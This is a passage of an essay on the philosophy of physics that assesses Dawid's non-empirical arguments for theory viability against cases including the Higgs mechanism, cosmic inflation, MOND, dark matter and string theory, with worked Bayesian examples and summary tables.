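But ordinary testing supports only part of the argument. Suppose a physicist in 2000 was 95% sure that the tested part of the standard model would hold up at the collider's energies, and 90% sure that only the Higgs mechanism could make it agree with the measured masses. By those estimates, the mechanism had at least an 85% chance of being viable. The 95% came from testing one theory, but the 90% was a judgement that nobody had missed an alternative. A record of similar judgements would help to show whether physicists make them well, so the meta-inductive argument has a role here, though a smaller one than Dawid gives it.

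Another difficulty is that Wolf looked for the patterns among successes, and some notable failures fit them just as well. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 he tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it does not exist. Newton's theory was slightly wrong near the Sun, and general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit in 1915. In both cases, a very well tested theory needed an addition to fit the data.

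Direct consequences of tested theories can fail too. The best theories of classical physics, applied without any additions, imply the absurd result that the radiation inside a hot oven has infinite energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula that matched the measurements by supposing that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in packets of a fixed size. Nowry cites Planck's formula as a success that owed nothing to the unexpected explanations of the existing research programme.

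So a close connection to a tested theory makes an untested claim more credible but does not guarantee that it is true. The extension of general relativity to the whole universe, for example, agrees with observations only if most of the universe's contents are dark matter and dark energy. Nobody has yet identified either of them.

### What kind of sample these cases are

| What physicists proposed | Known alternatives before the test | What testing found |
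|---|---|---|
| Higgs mechanism | Few, with little support | Particle discovered in 2012 |
| Expanding universe | Static universe, until 1930 | Confirmed |
| Gravitational waves | Other theories of gravity, which also predicted waves | Detected |
| Atoms | Thermodynamics without atoms | Confirmed, but classical mechanics failed for molecules |
| Fresnel's ether | Stokes's ether, which earlier data contradicted | Failed in 1887 |
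| Sakurai's strong force | Several other theories | Failed, apart from some useful ideas |
| Supersymmetry at collider energies | Technicolor, extra dimensions | Not found |

Four of the seven theories succeeded. Dawid's stricter rule admits only theories without known alternatives, which leaves the Higgs mechanism, a success, and probably Fresnel's ether, a failure. Dawid would also include the standard model, making it two successes in three.

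None of these fractions estimates how often such theories succeed, because nobody drew the cases at random. Dawid and Wolf chose most of the successes to illustrate good reasoning, and Nowry and Ruiz de Olano chose failures to criticize Dawid. All of them chose from theories famous enough for historians to have written about.

Nowry suspects that Dawid's examples suffer from recency bias. In the early years of particle physics, theorists produced new ideas quickly and experimenters quickly ruled them out. Many of those ideas must have had no known rival before they were ruled out, and almost everyone has forgotten them. As an illustration, Nowry supposes that 10 of every 100 theories succeed, that all 10 had unexpected explanations and no known rivals, and that a quarter of the 90 failures had them too. Of the 32 or 33 theories with these advantages, 10 would succeed, or about 31%.

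Nowry assumed these figures rather than counting cases. The quarter is probably too high, because the no-alternatives argument requires a long and serious search for rivals, and a theory that lasted a few months would not have had one. If only a tenth of the failures qualified, the success rate would be 53%. The calculation does show that the number that matters is how many theories once seemed to have no alternative and then failed.

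Failures are hard to count even for well-documented periods. A success usually has a date, such as the announcement of the Higgs particle, but a failure often doesn't, because theorists adjust the theory, raise a predicted mass or move to other work without anyone recording the result. Theories that nobody managed to test aren't counted at all.

Even the best case raises Magnus and Callender's question of where one theory ends and another begins. Dawid calls the Higgs mechanism an essential part of the standard model and not an independent theory, but also a "separable" module whose viability physicists could discuss on its own. The 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson counts as one more test that the standard model passed on the first description, and as a new success in the record on the second. The expanding universe and gravitational waves can likewise be counted as two successes or as two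 tests of one theory, general relativity.

Dawid, Wolf, Nowry and Ruiz de Olano all argue from selected examples without providing a systematic count. Nowry adds that Dawid does not explain how to get from the examples to a probability. A historian could make a systematic count by listing every theory described as the only serious option in the review articles and conference summaries of, say, 1955 to 1975, and then finding out what became of each. Because the list would be fixed before anyone looked at the results, forgotten failures would be as likely to appear on it as the Higgs mechanism.

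## Whether cosmic inflation and string theory qualify

Nobody has made such a count, so judging a current theory by Dawid's arguments means comparing it with a handful of well-studied cases. Cosmic inflation is the easier theory to start with. It already agrees with a large body of data, and philosophers who accept Dawid's method disagree about it.

Alexei Starobinsky and Alan Guth independently proposed inflation around 1980. In the usual version, a field filled the very early universe with energy whose density barely fell as space expanded. General relativity implies that such energy makes space expand faster and faster, so the universe would have doubled in size at least eighty times in a tiny fraction of a second. The energy then turned into the matter and radiation of the hot big bang.

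This would solve two puzzles about the cosmic microwave background, the light left over from when the universe was about 380,000 years old. Its temperature is the same in every direction to within about one part in 100,000, yet in the older big bang model opposite sides of the sky had never been in contact. Space is also very nearly flat. The deviation from flatness is

|Ω − 1| = K / (a²H²)

where Ω is the density of the universe divided by the density that would make it exactly flat, K is a constant that depends on how curved space is, a is the size of the universe and H is its rate of expansion. In the older model a²H² kept falling for billions of years, so a slight curvature would have grown. Space must have been flat to better than one part in 10<sup>15</sup> one second after the big bang. During inflation H stays almost constant while a grows by a factor of about 10<sup>26</sup>, which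 reduces any curvature by a factor of about 10<sup>52</sup>. The temperature is uniform because everything we can see came from one tiny patch.

Physicists soon noticed that inflation would also explain where galaxies came from. Quantum fluctuations in the field would have stretched as space expanded, making some regions slightly denser than others. These differences would have had nearly the same strength at every scale. Satellites later found this pattern in the microwave background.

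### Dawid and McCoy's case for inflation

In 2017 the cosmologists Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb wrote in *Scientific American* that no data supported inflation and that repeated changes to the theory had made it untestable. Guth and thirty-two others, five of them Nobel laureates, replied that experiments had confirmed several of its key predictions. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* adds that Ellis, who wants physicists to insist on testability, counts inflation as well established. Physicists can evidently agree that theories must be testable and still disagree about which ones are.

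The critics' best point is that inflation is flexible. One survey counted 74 single-field versions, which make different predictions. If some version would fit almost any result, a good fit is weak evidence for inflation as a whole.

Dawid and Casey McCoy answered in 2023 that a flexible theory can still gain support if nothing else could explain the data. Suppose a physicist gives inflation a probability of 0.1 and thinks it had only a 5% chance of producing the detailed pattern that the satellites found. If the pattern was equally likely without inflation, finding it leaves the probability of inflation unchanged. But if a long search for other explanations has failed, the physicist may put the chance of the pattern without inflation at 0.2%. The probability of inflation then rises to about 0.74, although inflation never firmly predicted the pattern. More precise data can strengthen the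 argument, because a detailed pattern is harder for rival theories to match.

In the case for inflation, the failed search for alternatives strengthens the support that ordinary data give the theory, which is a more modest role than it has in the case for string theory. Dawid and McCoy also sketch a track record. Particle physicists had already built a successful theory around the Higgs field, which is of the same general type as the field proposed in inflation, and cosmologists had successfully applied general relativity far beyond the solar system. Dawid and McCoy do not claim that this makes a strong case, and they leave that judgement to physicists.

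### Wolf's reply

Wolf accepts Dawid's method but concludes that inflation does not yet pass. He finds its unexpected explanations impressive. Guth was studying particle physics at very high energies and Starobinsky was studying quantum corrections to general relativity, and neither had set out to explain galaxies.

Some of these successes are not unique to inflation, however. According to the formula above, anything that makes a²H² grow will flatten space. Inflation does this by increasing a, and slow contraction does it because a barely changes while H, now a rate of contraction, becomes enormous. Bouncing cosmologies, in which an earlier universe shrank and then rebounded into ours, rely on this effect. Flatness and uniformity are therefore evidence that something made a²H² grow, but only weak evidence for inflation in particular.

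Bouncing models are also the main reason the no-alternatives argument is weak for inflation. But many of these models become unstable at the rebound unless theorists modify gravity, and the best-known kind, the ekpyrotic models, also needs an extra field to produce the right density pattern. Roger Penrose pointed out a comparable problem for inflation in 1989. A universe that began in a random state would almost certainly have been too disordered for inflation to start. Wolf thinks it is too early to say which problems are worse.

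Newer data have not settled the matter. Cosmologists describe how the strength of the early fluctuations varies with scale by a number n, which would be exactly 1 if they were equally strong at every scale. Afshordi (2026), in *Sharper Eyes to see Universe's First Instant*, lists five accounts of the first instant, some without inflation, that predict values between about 0.96 and 0.983. Starobinsky's version of inflation gives

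n = 1 − 2/N

where N measures how much the universe still had to expand when the fluctuations formed. N is usually between 50 and 60, so n should be 0.960 to 0.967. In *Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum* (2026), Renée Hložek, Afshordi and colleagues combined the latest measurements and excluded this version at about 95% confidence, along with a rival that Afshordi himself had helped to propose. But that result assumes standard values for the neutrinos' masses and for the number of light particle species. When they let both vary, along with a possible drift of n with scale, they found n = 0.976 ± 0.006, which is consistent with both theories.

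So the physicist in the example could hardly keep 0.2% as the chance of the observed pattern without inflation. If the known rivals raise that chance to 2%, the probability of inflation rises from 0.1 to only 0.22.

Wolf's main disagreement with Dawid and McCoy is about the track record. Inflation has neither of the close connections to a tested theory that he finds in the historical successes. General relativity does not imply it, and the standard model of cosmology is consistent without it. That model reproduces what we observe if we assume that the universe began almost perfectly flat and uniform. John Earman and Jesús Mosterín argued in 1999 that explanations everywhere else in physics also combine laws with starting conditions.

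Most cosmologists find those starting conditions too special to accept as a brute fact. But calling them improbable requires a probability for each way a universe could begin. There are infinitely many possibilities, and the answer depends on arbitrary choices about where to cut them off. McCoy himself argued, before writing with Dawid, that physicists lack a good justification for calling these conditions improbable. Wolf concludes that inflation's explanations give physicists a very good reason to pursue the theory, but not to believe it.

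One could object that Wolf sets the bar too high, since scientists often accept a theory because it explains something that would otherwise be a coincidence. A simpler problem for inflation is that, under Dawid's stricter rule, the track record includes only theories that had no known rivals when physicists came to trust them. Inflation has rivals in bouncing models, so the record's success rate doesn't apply to it, however high that rate is. Bouncing models therefore weaken two of the three arguments for inflation, the one from a lack of alternatives and the one from the track record.

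### What primordial gravitational waves would change

Inflation would have produced gravitational waves as well as density fluctuations. The waves would have left a faint swirling pattern, known as B-modes, in the polarization of the microwave background. Nobody has found it. In 2014 the BICEP2 team at the South Pole announced that they had, but the signal turned out to come from dust in our galaxy. *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* (2026) reports that a joint analysis with the Planck satellite team then set a limit of r < 0.12, where r is the strength of the waves relative to the density fluctuations.

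The limit has since tightened to 0.09, then 0.062, then 0.036, according to *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025), which also mentions a reanalysis that reached 0.032. These limits have ruled out some of the simplest versions of inflation, which predicted r of about 0.13 or more. Starobinsky's version predicts r = 12/N², which gives a value between 0.003 and 0.005, well below the limit.

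Steiger, Ade and colleagues (2026), in *Status of BICEP Array and Integration of the 220/270 GHz Receiver*, say that the tightest published result still uses data only up to 2018, and that an analysis of data up to 2024 is in preparation. They aim to reduce the uncertainty in r from 0.009 to about 0.001 by 2034, which would be enough to see the waves that Starobinsky's version predicts. The goal depends on removing the effects of dust and of galaxies that bend the light on its way to us. (They trust the forecast partly because the team's earlier forecasts proved accurate, which is an argument from a track record.)

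A second search began in earnest in November 2026, when the Simons Observatory in Chile became fully operational. The observatory is expected to need a few years of data before it could detect the pattern, according to UT Austin's *Now Fully Online, Simons Observatory Begins Probe of Universe’s Birth*. Wang (2026) reports in the Chinese article *西蒙斯天文台捕捉古老“余晖”，观测早期宇宙* that CMB-S4, which would have been more sensitive, has been cancelled, so there will be no larger American successor for now.

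*Optical characterization of the BICEP array 150 and 220/270GHz CMB polarimeters* (2026) describes a detection of primordial gravitational waves as direct evidence for inflation. Wolf is more careful, because some bouncing models also produce gravitational waves, and so would cosmic strings, thread-like defects that might have formed as the early universe cooled and are unrelated to the strings of string theory. The details of the signal could distinguish these sources. Cosmic strings and similar sources could not have made waves longer than the distance light had travelled when the waves formed, so their signal would fade at the largest scales. *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026) limits waves of this kind to less than 0.8% of the strength of the density fluctuations. *Phase-resolved field-space distance criteria in ekpyrotic, bouncing and cyclic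 cosmologies* (2026) concludes that waves of nearly equal strength at all scales would count strongly against the simplest ekpyrotic models, but not against every bouncing model.

Wolf thinks that detecting primordial gravitational waves with the right properties would put inflation in much the same position as the Higgs mechanism before 2012. The standard model of cosmology would contradict the data unless physicists added inflation, and the detection would rule out several of inflation's rivals. He is probably right, but most of the new support would be ordinary evidence, because inflation predicts the waves. Dawid's arguments would only have to support the judgement that nothing else could have produced them.

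Failing to find the waves would matter less than finding them, because many versions of inflation predict waves too weak to detect. Suppose a physicist gives inflation a probability of 0.5, and the new searches would find the waves with a probability of 0.5 if inflation happened and 0.05 if it did not. A detection would raise the probability of inflation to 0.91, and a failure would lower it only to 0.34.

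### A contrast case: MOND and dark matter

Dawid's arguments would be of little use if they supported every theory with enthusiastic advocates. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid therefore applied them to MOND, Milgrom's alternative to dark matter, and found that they did not make a convincing case for it.

MOND has a remarkable success to its credit. Milgrom proposed that below an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres per second squared, the true acceleration is √(g a₀), where g is the acceleration that Newton's theory gives. For a star at distance R from the centre of a galaxy of visible mass M, g is GM/R², G being Newton's constant of gravitation. A star moving in a circle at speed v has an acceleration of v²/R, so

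v²/R = √(GM a₀)/R, and therefore v⁴ = GM a₀

The distance R cancels, so stars in the outskirts should all orbit at the same speed, as astronomers observe. The formula also implies that a galaxy with sixteen times the visible mass should rotate twice as fast, and this relation holds for galaxies over a wide range of sizes. The dark matter theory has no equally simple mechanism that makes the speed follow the visible mass this closely.

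MOND's defenders often cite Karl Popper's demand that theories take risks, but De Baerdemaeker and Dawid think the defenders are really making a no-alternatives argument, that no other theory explains the regularities in galaxies in the same simple and testable way. This does not support MOND's viability, because a viable theory has to agree with the data but does not have to explain them simply. If the regularities came from the way galaxies form, MOND would be wrong even though it was the only theory that met its defenders' standard.

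Dark matter has the advantage on the requirement that does matter, agreement with all the data. The microwave background, the bending of light by clusters and the growth of galaxies all point to about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. MOND still needs some unseen matter in clusters, and its original form made no predictions about the microwave background. Theorists have since built relativistic versions with extra fields that fit the microwave background data. In the 2020s, teams using data from the Gaia satellite tested MOND on pairs of stars that orbit each other at great distances, and they reached opposite conclusions.

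The case for dark matter is not perfect either. After decades of searching, nobody has detected a particle of it. Astronomers had earlier inferred two unseen planets from their gravity, and found Neptune but not Vulcan. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* also recalls that astronomers had much of the relevant data before they took them as evidence of dark matter, which they did once cosmology had become an established discipline and theorists wanted enough matter for a closed universe. Even with dark matter, there is not enough matter for that, so a mistaken preference helped to make a good theory popular. If the same preference had led to a bad theory, a community that seemed to have no alternatives might have been confidently wrong.

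De Baerdemaeker and Dawid's analysis of MOND shows that the method can reject a theory, but this was an easy test because most physicists had already rejected MOND. Wolf's conclusion about inflation is more informative, because he used Dawid's arguments to withhold support from a theory that most cosmologists favour.

### Is string theory the only way to extend particle physics to gravity?

Unlike inflation's supporters, string theory's supporters have no data of their own to interpret, but they have a stronger claim that their theory has no rivals.

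The claim rests on a difficulty with treating gravity like the other forces. The effective strength of gravity between two colliding particles is roughly

(E / E<sub>P</sub>)²

where E is the energy of the collision and E<sub>P</sub>, the Planck energy, is about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> GeV. At the Large Hadron Collider this comes to about 10<sup>−30</sup>, so physicists can ignore it. Near the Planck energy it approaches 1, and every further step in the calculation produces new infinities that only new measurements could remove. Physicists would need infinitely many measurements before they could predict anything. Strings avoid this because they are spread out and never meet at a single point. Joseph Polchinski argued that replacing points with strings is the only known way to do this without letting effects precede their causes or letting probabilities add up to something other than 1.

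Wolf finds this argument interesting only if the quantum principles behind the standard model hold unchanged down to the smallest scales. Loop quantum gravity theorists start instead from general relativity's description of space, apply quantum mechanics to it, and find that areas come in tiny indivisible amounts. They do not try to unify the forces. Rovelli pointed out that they too see their theory as having no rival, given their assumptions.

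Dawid describes the difference similarly in his recent essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas. String theorists begin with the whole framework of particle physics and work towards gravity, while smaller groups begin with only the basic principles of quantum mechanics. Particle physics has more detailed experimental support, which favours string theory. But general relativity has also passed every test so far, and most string calculations use a fixed background, which conflicts with it.

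Physicists have recently tried to derive string theory instead of assuming it. *Reabre Teoría de cuerdas el debate sobre la naturaleza del cosmos* (2026), an article in the Mexican newspaper NVI Noticias, reports that researchers led from Caltech have shown it to be the only logical answer. Such work usually starts from assumptions about how particles scatter at extremely high energies and shows that only the formulas of string theory satisfy them. A proof of this kind is better than a failed search for alternatives, since it also rules out rivals that nobody has thought of. But it rules out only rivals that satisfy the assumptions, which nobody can test at those energies. If a physicist gives the assumptions a probability of 0.5, the proof cannot make string theory more than 50% probable by that route.

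### Black hole entropy as an unexpected explanation

The most admired unexpected explanation in string theory is Strominger and Vafa's count of the internal states of black holes. The entropy that Bekenstein and Hawking had predicted is

S = A / 4

where A is the area of its surface in units of the Planck length squared. Strominger and Vafa studied a type of black hole that three whole numbers describe, p, q and n. When they counted the arrangements of strings and related objects with the same three numbers, they found an entropy of

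S = 2π√(pqn)

which is exactly a quarter of the area. They had nothing to adjust, so the factor of a quarter could easily have come out wrong.

String theory gives an exact entropy for idealized black holes unlike any that astronomers have seen. Loop quantum gravity applies to more realistic black holes and also gives an entropy proportional to the area, but its theorists get the factor of a quarter by choosing the value of an unknown constant.

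The physicist Steven Carlip has pointed out that several quite different approaches give the same black hole entropy, and has suggested that some symmetry near the black hole's surface may fix it whatever the underlying states are. If so, any decent quantum theory of gravity would give the right entropy, and this success would be poor evidence for a particular theory. Dawid concedes that a hidden link of this kind between problems can weaken an argument from unexpected explanations.

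The entropy is itself a theoretical result. A black hole as heavy as the Sun should have a temperature of less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than the microwave background around it, so nobody can observe its glow. Although the match shows that string theory agrees with general relativity and quantum theory where it should, which many theories fail to do, it doesn't show that string theory describes nature correctly.

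In a comment on Woit's blog, Smolin said that loop quantum gravity satisfies all three of Dawid's criteria very well, as does another approach, asymptotic safety. He concluded that the criteria cannot help when several programmes compete. That is too pessimistic, since one programme could still satisfy them much better than another. But Smolin's claim is awkward for Dawid, because a theory that meets the criteria is supposed to have no rivals. *No alternative to proliferation* contains a similar complaint, that Dawid's evaluation of string theory's achievements is "overly generous".

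### How far the standard model's record reaches

Experiments have confirmed all the main parts of the standard model, and string theorists use many of the same principles. That success could reasonably count in favor of a new particle theory at slightly higher energies. String theorists want to extend this argument to the Planck energy, about 10<sup>15</sup> times higher than any collider has reached.

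A simple calculation shows how much that distance matters. Quantum field theory, the framework of the standard model, has worked from about one electronvolt, the energy of visible light, to about 10<sup>13</sup> electronvolts, a range of thirteen powers of ten. If we treat each power of ten as a test that the framework passed, and start by considering every success rate equally likely, the chance that it will pass the next test is 14/15, or 93%. The chance that it will pass the next fifteen in a row, which would take it to the Planck energy, is only 14/29, or 48%.

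The 48% estimate is probably too generous, though it is higher than a sceptic might expect. Gravity was negligible in all thirteen tests and becomes strong only at the end of the next fifteen. The same problem arises with Lipton's ravens, where the cause of a surprise would be present in the Arctic but absent in Britain. The 48% is also only the chance that the principles survive. String theory needs them to survive, but it could still be wrong if they do.

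Cosmologists' extension of general relativity over a similar range of distances is only a partial precedent, because they were applying one finished theory.

String theory also differs in kind from most of the record because, as Dawid told 3:16 AM, it is an untested framework, not a model within a tested one. General relativity was also a new framework, but *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* objects to it as a precedent because Einstein checked it against observations as he built it, while other theories of gravity were in circulation. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated 18 from an early version of the theory. In November 1915 the final version gave 43, and Einstein published the result within days. So physicists never had to trust general relativity without supporting data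 just because it had no rivals.

Atomism is the main precedent if only frameworks that went untested for a long time count, and its record is mixed. Including models within frameworks gives a longer but less relevant track record.

Some of the evidence also counts against string theory. The Large Hadron Collider has not found supersymmetry. String theorists find it much easier to build versions of the theory with a negative cosmological constant than with a positive one, although the accelerating expansion of the universe requires a positive value or something that acts like one. They still dispute whether a suitable version with a positive constant exists. Since 2024 the DESI survey of galaxies has found hints that dark energy is weakening, which would suit some string theorists better than a cosmological constant.

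In his essay, Dawid nevertheless says that the arguments for string theory's viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. This is defensible for the arguments from the lack of rivals and from unexpected explanations, but harder to defend for the argument from the track record, because supersymmetry was the closest thing to a test that the programme's methods faced in that time. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, describes the dispute as a "forever war".

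Experimenters could still test an assumption of string theory without reaching the Planck energy. Smolin mentions a proposal by Lajos Diósi and Penrose that gravity prevents large objects from being in two places at once. If experimenters confirmed it, they would show that quantum mechanics fails where string theorists assume it holds.

### A theory that nobody can write down

After half a century, string theorists have approximate calculations and many links between them, but no complete set of equations. Dawid calls this chronic incompleteness, and in *Chronic Incompleteness, Final Theory Claims, and the Lack of Free Parameters* (2018) he argues that it may have the same source as the theory's claim to be final.

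That source is the lack of adjustable numbers. The standard model contains about twenty numbers that physicists have to measure, such as the strength of the electric force, roughly 1/137. String theory has none at the fundamental level, because the strength of its forces depends on the state the universe is in. This makes it look final, since it leaves nothing for a deeper theory to explain. But physicists normally build a quantum theory from a classical one that it resembles in some limit. Dawid suggests that without an adjustable number the full theory has no such limit, so physicists might have found the final theory and still be unable to formulate it.

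Dawid also considers the more radical possibility that no complete set of equations exists. String theory would then be a shell around many separate descriptions of possible universes. Each description would give definite numbers, but nobody could calculate how probable each one was. He compares this to a leaf in the wind, whose path obeys the laws of physics but cannot be calculated. He still defended the link between finality and incompleteness in a 2023 talk.

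In *The Chronic Incompleteness of String Theory*, Woit asks how anyone can know that a theory has no adjustable numbers without knowing what the theory is. He points out that physicists fully understand some quantum systems with no classical counterpart, such as the qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. He thinks the simplest explanation is that the programme has failed, and that accepting a final theory nobody can ever define would be closer to theology than to science.

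Woit's example shows that a theory can have a complete formulation without a classical limit, so Dawid's explanation is at best partial. It does not show that string theory has failed, because physicists may not have found the equations yet. Either way, incompleteness weakens the case for viability, because Dawid requires a theory to make predictions in principle. If string theory is only a shell, only its individual descriptions could be viable, and none of the three arguments favours one description over the others.

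Incompleteness also affects the track record. Dawid defends string theory against the charge of failure by writing that fundamental physics has changed so much that there is little reason to judge it by past standards. But he had earlier argued that string theory deserves trust because it resembles the physics that came before it. If old standards no longer apply, old success rates may not apply either. A commenter on Woit's post, evidently the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, noticed the same tension.

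Loop quantum gravity has the same problems. Its theorists have not shown that their tiny pieces of space generally combine into the smooth space-time of general relativity, and no theory built by their methods has passed a test. Both programmes inherit tested principles but lack a track record of their own.

The table sets out what supporters and critics say about each theory.

| Theory | Lack of alternatives | Unexpected explanations | Track record |
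|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic inflation | For: decades of searching have produced no rival that most cosmologists prefer. Against: bouncing models remain live rivals. | For: flatness, uniformity and the pattern of density fluctuations, which Wolf also finds impressive. Against: contraction also explains flatness and uniformity. | For: the Higgs field and the extension of general relativity. Against: the standard model of cosmology is consistent without inflation. |
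| MOND | For: no other theory explains galaxies so simply. Against: simplicity is not needed for viability, and dark matter is a strong rival. | For: several regularities from one constant. Against: they may all come from the way galaxies form. | For: a resemblance to Bohr's quantum postulates. Against: cherry-picking. |
| Dark matter | For: nothing else fits galaxies, clusters and the microwave background so well. Against: MOND does better on galaxies. | For: the microwave background fits a theory that began with galaxies and clusters. Against: it did not predict MOND's regularities. | For: Neptune. Against: Vulcan, and no particle so far. |
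| String theory | For: the only known way to extend particle physics to gravity. Against: only if its principles hold at all energies. | For: the graviton and black hole entropy. Against: other approaches also give the entropy. | For: the standard model. Against: a jump of fifteen powers of ten, a new and incomplete framework, and no supersymmetry so far. |
| Loop quantum gravity | For: the only option if one starts from general relativity's account of space. Against: string theory, which also unifies the forces. | For: entropy for realistic black holes. Against: it requires an adjusted constant. | For: general relativity and quantum mechanics. Against: no tested theory came from its methods. |
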